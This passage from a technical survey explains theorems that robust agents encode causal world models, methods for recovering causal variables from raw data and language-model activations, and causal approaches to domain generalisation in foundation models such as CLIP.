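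The simulation shows that the extraction works for imperfect agents, at least with two variables. It does not show that training produces such agents, because Richens and Everitt calculated the agent's decisions from the true environment. They suggest using the procedure in medicine, where doctors may be able to treat two diseases but not observe either directly. If treating one disease affects when doctors prescribe pain relief, those decisions could reveal whether one disease causes the other.

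### A limit on what training can guarantee

The theorems imply that some guarantees are impossible. Suppose a hospital has plenty of records of a feature X and an illness Y, and wants a model with low regret after any known local shift in X or Y. By Theorem 2, such a model would reveal whether X causes Y or Y causes X, unless the effect was very weak. The hospital's records are generally consistent with both directions, so no algorithm can guarantee low regret from them without further assumptions. Unlabelled data from shifted populations may help. For example, if a change known to act only on Y alters the distribution of X, Y must be a cause of X.

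Transportability theory gives similar limits, but it assumes that everything the learner knows in advance is in the form of a causal graph. Neural networks have other built-in tendencies, such as a preference for simple functions, which might have been enough for good decisions without a causal model. Richens and Everitt's proof applies however the agent arrives at its policy, so any agent that meets its conditions must have learned a causal model, whatever its built-in tendencies.

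### How demanding the conditions are

In the example, the agent sees nothing, so someone must tell it p. Otherwise it would have to make the same guess under every shift, and its regret would be 1 whenever the tester forced Y to the other value.

Richens and Everitt defend this assumption by arguing that known shifts are the easier case. An agent that copes without knowing the shift would cope equally well if told what it was, because it could ignore the information. The harder task therefore requires all the knowledge that the easier one does. This is correct, but when an agent's observations don't reveal the shift, no agent can have low regret under every shift, so the theorem is vacuously true because no agent meets its condition. In other cases, an agent can infer the shift. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that treats shifts as interventions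 on a causal model and updates its beliefs about the current state and the current environment together.

Theorems 1 and 2 apply to any procedure that produces a good policy for each environment, including trial and error with new data after each shift. An agent could pass the test in the example by watching Y a thousand times after each intervention and guessing the more common value. A tester could still extract the causal model by comparing the agent's guesses, but the information that X affects Y would have come from the tester's interventions, not from anything the agent knew in advance. The conclusion that the agent itself has learned a causal model is therefore convincing only for agents that adapt without new data, which is the case Richens and Everitt have in mind.

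The set of shifts is also very large. It includes interventions on every variable upstream of the utility, and mixtures of these can produce any distribution over those variables. The tabular benchmarks in the previous section covered far fewer shifts, so the success of ERM there does not conflict with the theorem. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have less complete causal knowledge. In the example, an agent tested only under do(X = 1) and do(X = 0) would guess 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Those guesses prove that X affects Y, but they show only that the probability of Y = 1 is above a half in one case and below it in the other.

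Richens and Everitt assumed that an agent's decisions are unmediated, which excludes most robots and other control systems because they change their environment. They expected their results to hold without this assumption, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved that they do. Ceriscioli and Mohan also give conditions under which the policies of one robust agent are enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

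An agent can meet every condition without containing anything that looks like a causal graph. The theorem shows that an observer who knows the utility function and the list of variables can calculate the causal model from the agent's policies. Richens and Everitt call the policies and the model "informationally equivalent". A lookup table with the right guess for every shift would meet the conditions too. Its entries would change at p = 0.625, from which an observer could work out the 0.8, but the table would not contain that number. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous enough to cover even a policy that contains a model implicitly. To find out where or how a network stores causal knowledge, researchers have to examine its activations.

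### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue many goals in one environment, rather than agents that face many environments. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which state it is in. In state s, action a leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The paper defines a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities.

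A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a workshop and then picking up a tool, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. An observer can then estimate each transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

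√( 2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] ).

The method again looks for the point at which a choice changes. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. A robot achieves its goal if it turns left and the door then opens on at most k of its next ten presses, or if it turns right and the door opens on more than k. A competent robot turns right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards, because the door will probably open more than six times but not more than seven. The observer therefore estimates the probability at 7/10. Using more presses makes the estimate more precise.

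For this door, with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the maximum error is about 0.07. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the maximum error is about 0.015. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that such a transition is possible.

A second theorem shows that agents pursuing only immediate goals don't need a world model. To reach a state in one step, an agent has to know which action is most likely to lead there, but not how likely it is to do so. An optimal policy can therefore be consistent with any value between 0 and 1 for each individual transition probability.

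Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and longer records produced agents that could achieve deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret stayed low. In practice, it may therefore be possible to extract a good model from an agent that is only usually competent, though this was tested in just one small environment.

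The extracted model is causal only in a limited sense, because it predicts the effects of the agent's own actions but may not show how parts of the environment affect one another. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X causes Y within one time step. To plan, the agent needs only the probability of each combination of X and Y after each action, and almost any such set of probabilities could arise whether X causes Y or Y causes X. The agent would need to know the direction only if something else intervened, for example by fixing Y. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one.

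### Random choices, hidden states and partial competence

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees its state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions if δ is below ½. This limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two bets by coin toss would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet we could learn nothing about the door from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that goals with two alternative sequences are enough to extract the model, so the agent has to be competent at far fewer goals.

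The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes admits is counterintuitive. In that case, an optimal agent can choose the better bet and then act at random. With no time limit, it will eventually press the button often enough, though it may never find out that it has achieved the goal. It only has to know which bet is more likely to win. If the goals referred to what the agent observes rather than to the hidden states, it could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying environment. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate the result.

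This case shows how close the theorem's assumption is to its conclusion. The proofs rely on goals that are bets about how often a transition occurs, and an agent that wins nearly all such bets must know the transition probabilities almost by definition. The proofs need only a small set of these goals, but being good at everyday tasks does not show that an agent is good at these.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement of competence at every goal with a limit on average regret, δ̄, over a set of similar bets. With one choice of constants, the average error of the extracted model is at most

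1.73/√n + 1.5·δ̄,

plus a term of order 1/n, where n is the number of attempts in each bet. Longer bets shrink the first term but not the second, so an agent with an average regret of 0.02 could leave an error of 0.03 however long the bets are. If the agent's actions count as interventions, the result gives the probabilities of the next state under do(a). These belong to the second rung of Pearl's ladder. Nayebi proves that they do not in general settle third-rung questions, such as whether the door would have opened if the robot had pressed a different button.

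When the agent can't see the whole state, Nayebi's results concern its memory instead of the hidden transition probabilities. If two histories call for clearly different bets, an agent with low regret has to remember enough to tell them apart, but it doesn't have to track distinctions that are irrelevant to its goals.

Real agents are often good at some tasks and poor at others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent falls short of the required success rate on some set of goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same policy would meet the requirement. The policy is then compatible with both environments, so it does not identify the true transition probabilities. The paper also argues that general agents tend to be near-optimal only at certain critical transitions, such as bottlenecks that many routes pass through, and gives guarantees for the model only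 at those transitions.

A similar problem affects predictions about new environments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs internal models that all fit an agent's observed behaviour but imply opposite preferences between two decisions once the environment changes. An evaluator who has watched an agent only under ordinary conditions may therefore be unable to tell which decision it will prefer under new ones.

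## Recovering causal variables from raw data

Most of the methods described so far start from a list of meaningful variables, such as age, treatment and survival. Schölkopf and colleagues note that most research on causality does too, and that whoever chooses what to measure has already supplied much of the causal knowledge. Raw data have no such list. A pixel near the corner of a photo may show a cow in one picture and sky in the next, so it has no fixed mechanism and is not a sensible target for an intervention. The hundredth word of a text has the same problem. So do many activations in a language model, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Invariant risk minimisation can take pixels as input, but it does not separate the variables behind an image.

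Causal representation learning (CRL) tries to find those variables. It assumes that

x = g(c),

where x is the raw data, c = (c₁, …, cₙ) is a much shorter list of latent (unobserved) variables, and g is an unknown mixing function that never maps two different values of c to the same x. For a photograph of a room, c might include the brightness of a lamp and the height of the camera, and g would be the process that turns them into pixels. The latents follow a structural causal model of their own. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen list three things to learn: the latents themselves, the graph that connects them and the mechanisms along its arrows.

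### Why one data set is not enough

No method can recover c exactly, because nothing in x shows which latent comes first or what units it has. Suppose a learner finds another model, x = ĝ(ĉ), that satisfies the same assumptions and produces the same distribution of x in every environment. The latents are identifiable up to permutation and rescaling if every such model has

ĉ = P·D·c,

where D is a diagonal matrix that multiplies each latent by a non-zero number and P is a matrix that reorders them. The learner might then give the camera's height in feet instead of metres and list it second instead of first, but would not mix it with the lamp's brightness. Theorems about nonlinear mixing often allow a little more, such as replacing a latent by an invertible function of itself.

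With data from only one distribution, even independent latents can fail this test. Let c₁ and c₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

ĉ₁ = (c₁ − c₂)/√2,  ĉ₂ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2.

The new variables also have variance 1 and a covariance of zero, so they are again independent standard Gaussians. A model that uses them as its latents and undoes the rotation inside ĝ generates exactly the same data. The same is true for any other rotation angle. But the two models predict different effects of interventions, because changing ĉ₁ alone changes both the lamp and the camera.

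If the mixing is linear, the latent variables can be recovered when they are independent and non-Gaussian, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. For example, the values of two independent uniform variables fill a square. If the square is rotated by 45 degrees, knowing one coordinate narrows the range of the other, so the rotated variables are no longer independent. Independent component analysis uses this kind of dependence to find the original axes.

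Nonlinear mixing removes that evidence. For example, one can transform each uniform variable into a Gaussian, rotate the pair and transform the results back into uniform variables. The new variables are independent, like the originals, but each depends on both c₁ and c₂. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, showed that for any two or more independent latents with a density, there are infinitely many alternative solutions in which each latent depends on all the original ones.

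The theorem leaves open whether real images have extra structure that suits the networks people use. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets with known factors, such as shape and position. They compared six methods, all based on autoencoders, which compress an image into ten numbers and reconstruct it from them. Each method adds a penalty meant to put one factor in each number. The random seed and the strength of the penalty affected how well a model separated the factors more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They also found no evidence that models which separated the factors better needed fewer examples to learn later tasks.

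### What a second environment adds

Now suppose the mixing is linear, x = A·c, and the same two latents appear in a second environment where the variance of c₁ has risen to 4. The variances have gone from (1, 1) to (4, 1), and A has stayed the same. With D = diag(4, 1), the covariance matrices of x are

Σ₁ = A·Aᵀ  and  Σ₂ = A·D·Aᵀ,

so

Σ₂·Σ₁⁻¹ = A·D·Aᵀ·(Aᵀ)⁻¹·A⁻¹ = A·D·A⁻¹.

The left-hand side contains only measurable quantities. The right-hand side has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and its eigenvectors are the columns of A, up to scale.

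For example, let x₁ = 2c₁ + c₂ and x₂ = c₁ + c₂, so that the columns of A are (2, 1) and (1, 1). In the first environment, x₁ and x₂ have variances 5 and 2 and covariance 3. In the second, they have variances 17 and 5 and covariance 9. The product Σ₂·Σ₁⁻¹ has rows (7, −6) and (3, −2). Multiplying it by (2, 1) gives (8, 4), which is 4 times (2, 1), and multiplying it by (1, 1) leaves (1, 1) unchanged. The learner has found both columns, and inverting A then gives c₁ and c₂ up to order and scale. The rotated model no longer fits, because ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ have a covariance of 1.5 in the second environment and so are not independent.

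If both variances had risen to 4, the product would have been 4 times the identity matrix. Every vector is an eigenvector of that matrix, so the second environment would have added nothing. Nearly equal variances are also a problem. Parra and Sajda (2003) present this calculation as a general method in *Blind Source Separation via Generalized Eigenvalue Decomposition* and warn that it is not robust to estimation errors. Suppose A is the identity matrix and sampling error adds 0.05 to each off-diagonal entry of Σ₂·Σ₁⁻¹. The estimated axes are then off by about one degree if the variances are 4 and 1, but by more than 20 degrees if they are 1.1 and 1.

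The latents in this example do not affect each other. Let c₁ now be altitude and c₂ temperature, with c₁ := n₁ and c₂ := b·c₁ + n₂. If only the variances of the noise terms change, the calculation finds n₁ and n₂, which are the independent sources, but not the causal variables built from them. The learner could replace temperature with ĉ₂ = c₂ − k·c₁ for any k, because

ĉ₂ := (b − k)·c₁ + n₂

is an equally good causal model. With a suitable k, ĉ₂ is temperature corrected to sea level, and the arrow from altitude disappears altogether.

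If b also differs between environments, no single k can remove the arrow in all of them, so the learner can tell that altitude affects temperature. It still can't distinguish temperature from corrected temperature. It could if it knew that one of the environments had a hard intervention on temperature, which cuts the arrow and makes b zero. In that environment the second latent must be independent of altitude, which forces k to be 0.

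### Where identifying information can come from

Hard interventions on latent variables are often unrealistic. In genetics, RNA interference changes how active a gene is without removing the influence of the genes that regulate it. Experimenters may also change several latent variables at once, or not know which ones they have changed. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, compare theorems that allow soft interventions whose targets are unknown. The table lists the main assumptions of three earlier results, then those of their own.

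| Mechanisms between latents | Mixing | Latents changed per environment | What the theorem recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | One | Each latent, possibly mixed with its ancestors, and which latents are ancestors of which |
| Any, if the latents are bounded | Polynomial | One | Each latent and the whole graph |
| Any | Any smooth invertible function | Several | Each latent, possibly mixed with some neighbours, and a graph without arrowheads |
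| Nonlinear with additive Gaussian noise | Any smooth invertible function | Several | Each latent, possibly mixed with some of its parents, and the whole graph |

Ng and colleagues find the arrowheads from the curvature of the log density. For c₁ → c₂ with c₂ := f(c₁) + noise and all noise variances equal to 1, the log density is −c₁²/2 − (c₂ − f(c₁))²/2 plus a constant. Its second derivatives are

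with respect to c₂: −1,
with respect to c₁: −1 − f′(c₁)² + (c₂ − f(c₁))·f″(c₁).

The first is constant because c₂ has no children. The second varies if f is curved, because c₁ also appears in the mechanism of its child. The method looks for a latent with constant curvature, identifies its parents, removes it and repeats. In the example above, temperature would remain mixed with altitude, because altitude is one of the parents that the theorem cannot separate from temperature.

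The theorem requires environments that differ in enough ways. Based on the number of derivatives that must vary independently, two connected latent variables need at least eight environments, and ten fully connected ones need more than 200. Ng and colleagues tested the theory only in simulations. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) studies how to use fewer environments in the linear case, and notes that researchers know little about how CRL methods behave with finite samples.

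Structure over time can take the place of separate environments. Suppose two microphones record different linear mixtures of two voices, each of which gets louder and quieter. *Blind source separation of non-stationary sources using second-order statistics* proves that covariances alone identify the sources (here, the voices) when their power varies over time, whereas covariances leave a rotation undetermined when the sources are stationary and each moment is independent of the last. Hyvärinen's annotated list of papers, *Publications*, describes methods that provably recover independent components from nonlinear mixtures by using the components' structure over time.

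Many image models learn from pairs of observations by comparing two altered versions of one photograph, for example with different cropping or colours. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen treat the alteration as an intervention on "style" variables that leaves the "content" variables unchanged, and they allow content to affect style. Under some technical assumptions, common training methods of this kind recover the content variables as a group, up to an invertible transformation, but don't separate them from one another. Anything the alterations never change also counts as content, including the pasture behind a cow if no alteration replaces it.

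*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. If the environments vary enough and the learned representation has the same distribution in all of them, the method recovers the reward-relevant factors as a group.

Restricting g can also help. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe one such restriction, in which each latent variable moves x at right angles to the effects of the others. This rules out some known counterexamples for nonlinear mixing, but not the Gaussian rotation if the mixing is itself a rotation.

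### Sparse shift autoencoders

Nothing guarantees that each feature of a sparse autoencoder matches one concept. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) obtain such a guarantee in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* by training an autoencoder on the differences between pairs of texts. For instance, descriptions of two picture frames might differ in colour and material but not in shape.

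They assume that activations z are a linear function of concepts, z = A·c. A model may represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, in which case nobody can invert A. But the concepts that two texts share cancel out when one subtracts their activations, leaving

δz = A_V·δc,

where V is the set of concepts that ever change within a pair, A_V contains the columns of A for those concepts, and δc is the list of changes. A linear encoder r turns δz into a code and a linear decoder q turns the code back into δz. Training minimises

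E‖δz − q(r(δz))‖²,  subject to  E‖r(δz)‖₀ ≤ β,

where ‖·‖₀ counts the non-zero entries in the code. In practice the researchers limit the sum of the absolute values, which is easier to optimise.

Without the limit, the decoder is correct only up to an invertible linear transformation, so a steering vector taken from it could change every concept in V at once. To see how sparsity helps, suppose a third of the pairs differ only in sentiment, a third only in topic and a third in both. A code with one entry per concept has 4/3 non-zero entries on average. A code whose entries are "sentiment plus topic" and "topic" has 5/3, because a change of topic alone affects both entries. If β is 4/3, only the first code is allowed.

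The theorem generalises this example. It requires that:

- the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are varying concepts, and no two combinations of concept changes have the same effect on them
- for any two varying concepts, some pairs change the first but not the second, and others change the second but not the first
- the sizes of the changes vary continuously
- the code has exactly one entry per varying concept, and β equals the true average number of changes.

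The code then matches the concept changes up to permutation and rescaling, and each column of the decoder is a steering vector for one concept. Nobody has to label the concepts or construct pairs that differ in only one of them. The guarantee can hold even if every pair differs in all but one of the varying concepts.

The method fails when two concepts always change together. If every film review in the data is positive and every restaurant review is negative, any pair of reviews that differs in topic also differs in sentiment. The correct code and the mixed code both have two non-zero entries for each such pair, so they are equally sparse and the method cannot pick out the correct one.

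Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They scored it by matching each concept with a learned feature and averaging the absolute correlations, so a perfect score is 1. They compared it with linear probes trained on the concept labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
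| Words that change gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Words translated between English and French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The large advantage in the second row is expected under the theory, because the two kinds of translation are correlated and the method is meant to separate correlated concepts. But the word lists contain only about 100 to 200 pairs. On all four real data sets, the probes did better than the method, and its advantage over ordinary sparse autoencoders was sometimes negligible. In the smaller model Pythia-70M, an ordinary sparse autoencoder did better on sycophancy, with 0.49 against 0.43.

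Another experiment tested whether steering vectors transfer, by learning an English-to-French vector from words for occupations and applying it to words for household objects. Vectors from the new method moved the activations closer to those of the French words than vectors from ordinary sparse autoencoders did, and the latter did no better than simple baselines. The new method therefore succeeded out of distribution, though with a very simple concept.

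Better identification did not always mean better steering. On the word lists, the score was 0.99 when the code had exactly as many entries as there were varying concepts and between 0.70 and 0.76 when it had more, but the larger codes steered more accurately. Nobody knows how many concepts vary in ordinary text, so users will usually have to choose a larger code, which the theorem does not cover. Joshi and colleagues suggest that users could pair texts at random, but random pairs may differ in more concepts than the activations have dimensions, which the theorem doesn't cover either.

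### Choosing a graph and predicting in new domains

Many methods for stable prediction require the user to assume one kind of causal graph. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, relax this requirement. Their method, SaCRL, chooses among three graphs while it learns a representation φ(X) for predicting Y. This is a more modest aim than recovering each latent, because φ(X) may mix several of them. With E for the environment, each graph implies a different invariance:

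- If Y causes X, φ(X) should be independent of E given Y.
- If X causes Y and a hidden confounder affects the features, Y should be independent of E given φ(X).
- If a hidden confounder affects both Y and some of the features, φ(X) should be independent of E.

Enforcing the wrong condition can destroy useful information. In the second case, for example, a confounder may shift the causes of Y between environments, and enforcing the first condition would then force the representation to discard those causes.

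SaCRL measures how badly φ violates each condition, giving scores V₁, V₂ and V₃, and weights the three penalties by

αₖ = exp(−βVₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−βVⱼ).

β controls how strongly the weights favour the smallest violation. If the violations are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the weights are 40%, 33% and 27% at β = 1, but 87%, 12% and 2% at β = 10. Training starts with a small β, when the scores are still unreliable, and raises it gradually. In simulations where Y causes X, the method chose the right graph in 68% of runs with 500 examples and 95% with 5,000. On data generated from published causal networks in medicine and biology, it chose the right graph in 75% to 95% of runs.

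Behnam and Wang then compared its accuracy in new domains with that of other methods on three image benchmarks from DomainBed.

| Benchmark | ERM | IRM | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 74.3% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 56.5% | 56.1% | 59.6% |

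These gains of two to four points are larger than any that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found over ERM, but the comparison favours SaCRL. Behnam and Wang tuned the strength of its penalty on the test domain, and ERM has no penalty to tune. They also froze the pretrained network that processes the images. In one test they trained the whole network instead, with photographs as the new domain, and SaCRL scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Scores on photographs have little room to improve, so this result does not show how the methods would compare on sketches or cartoons.

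On Colored MNIST, SaCRL reached 45.2% in the test environment, against 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM. All three did worse than random guessing, and far worse than IRM did in Arjovsky and colleagues' original experiment. The misleading colours therefore still influenced SaCRL's predictions.

SaCRL also probably did not discover how the PACS images arose. It chose the first graph when paintings or sketches were held out, and the second when photographs or cartoons were. Holding out a different domain should not change whether an object's category causes its picture or the reverse, though Behnam and Wang take the switch as a sign that the method responds to the data. Their tests rejected all three invariances on every split, and they describe the chosen graph as only the closest of the three.

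### Assumptions that the data cannot confirm

An identifiability theorem applies only if its assumptions hold, and a good fit does not show that they do. The two Gaussian models related by a rotation fit equally well on both training and held-out data. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose identifiability as a standard for interpretability claims, but acknowledge that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires seeing one change while the other stays the same. They compare this to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one, which is impossible by looking or weighing but easy with a magnet.

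The two-environment calculation has the same weakness, because it returns an answer even when its assumptions are false. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with variance 1 in the first environment, and have variance 2.5 and covariance 1.5 in the second. The calculation gives the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 4 and 1, which implies that the latents are the sum and the difference of x₁ and x₂, and that the sum has become more variable. But x₁ and x₂ might themselves be the causal variables. If x₁ has variance 2.5 in the second environment and a new mechanism sets x₂ := 0.6·x₁ + noise of variance 1.6, the variances and covariance are the same.

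A third environment would provide a partial check. If A is fixed and the latents are independent, comparing any environment with the first must give the same eigenvectors. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated in the third environment, with variances of 3 and 1. The eigenvectors are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), so at least one assumption is wrong. If x₁ and x₂ are instead correlated and again have equal variances, the eigenvectors are the same as before. The model with an arrow from x₁ to x₂ could still fit, but only if the noise in x₂ happened to offset the strength of the arrow in both environments. That coincidence is unlikely under the principle of independent mechanisms, which is itself an assumption.

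## What the causal view says about foundation models

Foundation models learn by ordinary prediction on very broad data, without a causal graph or labels showing which environment each example came from. Many of them still work well in new settings. One causal explanation is that their data already cover so many environments that unreliable shortcuts no longer improve prediction.

### Broad data as many environments

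The earlier hospital example shows how this could work. X₁ causes the illness Y, and X₂ is a laboratory reading of Y with noise variance s². ERM on pooled data gives X₂ a weight of 1/(1 + average s²). If s² is 0.25 at every hospital, the weight is 0.8. If one hospital in ten has a faulty machine with s² = 100, the weight falls to 0.09, and ERM ends up close to the causal predictor without any penalty for instability. A flexible model can do better if its input reveals which machine took the reading, because it can give X₂ a large weight at the good hospitals and almost none at the faulty one.

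More data alone brings neither benefit. If every machine is precise, adding data from a million more hospitals will leave the weight at 0.8, and the model will fail at the first hospital with a faulty machine. In *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) warn that when all training environments share the same confounding, a model may learn spurious but stable correlations.

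Broad pretraining can therefore replace explicit causal assumptions when the data include the kind of change the model will face later, especially if the input shows which setting the model is in. It is a poor substitute when a new policy changes something that has never varied before. An earlier paper by the same group, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025), *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, argues that causal knowledge may emerge from scale but that nobody can guarantee or control this. The theorem that robust agents encode causal models does not provide that guarantee, because it assumes the robustness that broad training is supposed to produce.

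### Abduction and deduction

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, analyse how a predictor uses its input to guess at something hidden. In their running example, people on a panel answer questions about moral dilemmas. X is the question, Y the answer and U the values of the person answering, which nobody records. U affects Y, and also X, because people choose which questions to answer. Any prediction of the answer then has the form

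P(y | x) = Σ_u P(u | x) · P(y | x, u).

Abduction, P(u | x), infers what kind of person is likely to have answered. Deduction, P(y | x, u), predicts what such a person would say. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim assume that deduction is the same in every domain, while abduction changes because different panels attract different people.

Suppose a panel is asked whether to test a risky drug on a volunteer. Half the panel judge actions by their consequences, and 80% of them say yes, compared with 20% of the others, so 50% say yes overall. On a new panel where 90% judge by consequences, 74% would say yes. But rates of 60% and 40% would fit the first panel's answers just as well and imply 58% on the new panel. The data determine the combined prediction but not the two steps behind it, which is the "entanglement" of the title. If these were the only two possibilities, a forecast of 58% would have the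 smallest worst-case log loss, the usual penalty for predicted probabilities.

To search all the possibilities, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim start from a frozen pretrained representation φ(x) and assume that both steps are simple functions of it:

abduction in domain s = softmax(Aₛᵀφ(x)),  deduction = sigmoid(Dᵀφ(x)).

Softmax and sigmoid turn scores into probabilities. The matrix Aₛ differs between domains, and D is shared. Suppose there is a matrix L with AₛᵀL = I in every domain and DᵀL = 0. Moving φ(x) along L then changes what the model infers about the person without changing what it predicts each kind of person would say. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call such a move from one domain to another a transplant.

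Their result on transfer concerns what is left of φ(x) after removing the part along L:

W = (I − L·Aₛᵀ)·φ(x).

Under these assumptions, P(Y | W) is the same in every domain, including new ones. IRM is a method for finding such a representation; here, its existence follows from the assumption that deduction is shared. The proof also requires that every transplanted representation belongs to an input that could occur in the other domain, with matching frequencies. Nobody can check this for a domain without data. W alone does not give the best prediction, because it omits the clues about who is answering.

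Their algorithm, causal robust optimisation, doesn't use W. An adversary uses transplants to construct new domains consistent with the training data but hard for the current classifier. The learner then minimises its worst error over all the domains constructed so far. These two steps repeat until the worst error stops rising. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the resulting classifier is minimax over the domains the assumptions allow. The table compares the algorithm's accuracy with DomainBed's published results for 14 other methods, with no tuning on the test domain.

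| Benchmark | ERM | Best of the 14 methods | Causal robust optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, colours reversed | 10.0% | 10.5% | 76.0% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 86.3% | 84.6% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 68.7% | 69.3% |

The classifier behind the first result had probably learned to use colour in reverse, although Jalaldoust and Bareinboim attribute the result to reliance on shape. In their measurements, its error rate at many points in training was 35–42% in the training environments but only 22–30% in the reversed one. A classifier that ignored colour would do equally well in both. Using colour in reverse isn't invariance, though it is a sensible response to an adversary that can reverse the colours.

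On real images, the method scored 2.8 points higher than ERM on OfficeHome and 0.9 points lower on PACS. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim suggest that deduction changes in PACS, because an outline that reads as one object in a sketch may read as another in a photograph. They also built a data set of 42,000 answers to moral dilemmas by having a language model answer as people with 27 different sets of values. Their assumptions held up well on this data, but they had designed it to satisfy those assumptions and describe the exercise as a check of self-consistency.

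### Invariant factors in CLIP

CLIP is a vision-language model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. It turns images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and it classifies an image by finding the description with the most similar embedding. Without further training, it correctly classifies 96.1% of the images in PACS but only 34.2% of photographs from wildlife cameras.

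In *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025) first trained a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings of photographs from three camera locations and tested it on a fourth. Its accuracy averaged 60.2%, compared with 83.0% for a classifier trained on photographs from the test location. Fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on some species raised its accuracy on them from 33.9% to 63.6% at new locations, but lowered its accuracy on other species from 34.5% to 24.6%. CLIP's broad pretraining had not made it robust to a change of camera location, and further training on narrower data made it less general.

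Song and colleagues explain this with a causal model in which an animal's species influences both invariant latent factors, such as the shape of its beak, and variant ones, such as how its feathers look by day or night. Only the variant factors depend on the environment. They argue that CLIP's embedding is a linear mixture of both kinds, so some linear projection should recover the invariant factors.

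To find it, they make pairs of inputs that differ only in variant factors. They blur a photograph, change its colours or turn it grey, or ask a language model to rewrite its caption. If the original has the embedding (3, 1) and the recoloured copy (5, 2), recolouring moved it by (2, 1). The combination "first number minus twice the second" equals 1 for both, so it ignores the change. Their method, CLIP-ICM, looks for a matrix A with perpendicular columns of length 1 that minimises

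‖Z − A·Aᵀ·Z‖² + λ·‖Aᵀ·(Z − Z′)‖²,

where Z contains the original embeddings and Z′ the altered ones. The first term keeps as much information as possible, and the second removes whatever the alterations changed.

| Method | Wildlife cameras | Average of five DomainBed data sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 34.2% | 68.2% |
| Linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings | 60.2% | 74.4% |
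| CLIPOOD, an earlier fine-tuning method | 60.4% | 78.6% |
| CLIP-ICM, matching images to descriptions | 52.5% | 76.4% |
| CLIP-ICM with a linear classifier | 66.5% | 80.6% |

The projection improved the linear classifier by about six points both on the wildlife photographs and on average, a large gain by DomainBed's standards. Without a classifier, CLIP-ICM did worse than CLIPOOD on average, but it can handle classes that were not in the training data. On such classes it averaged about 70% over ten test domains, compared with 66% for CLIPOOD and 65% for unmodified CLIP.

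The choice of alterations is a causal assumption. Turning photographs grey assumes that colour does not identify the class, which would be a mistake for two birds that differ only in plumage colour. CLIP-ICM therefore adds a small amount of explicit causal knowledge to a broadly trained model, and the results suggest that the model had not learned this knowledge well enough on its own.

### Causal facts in text

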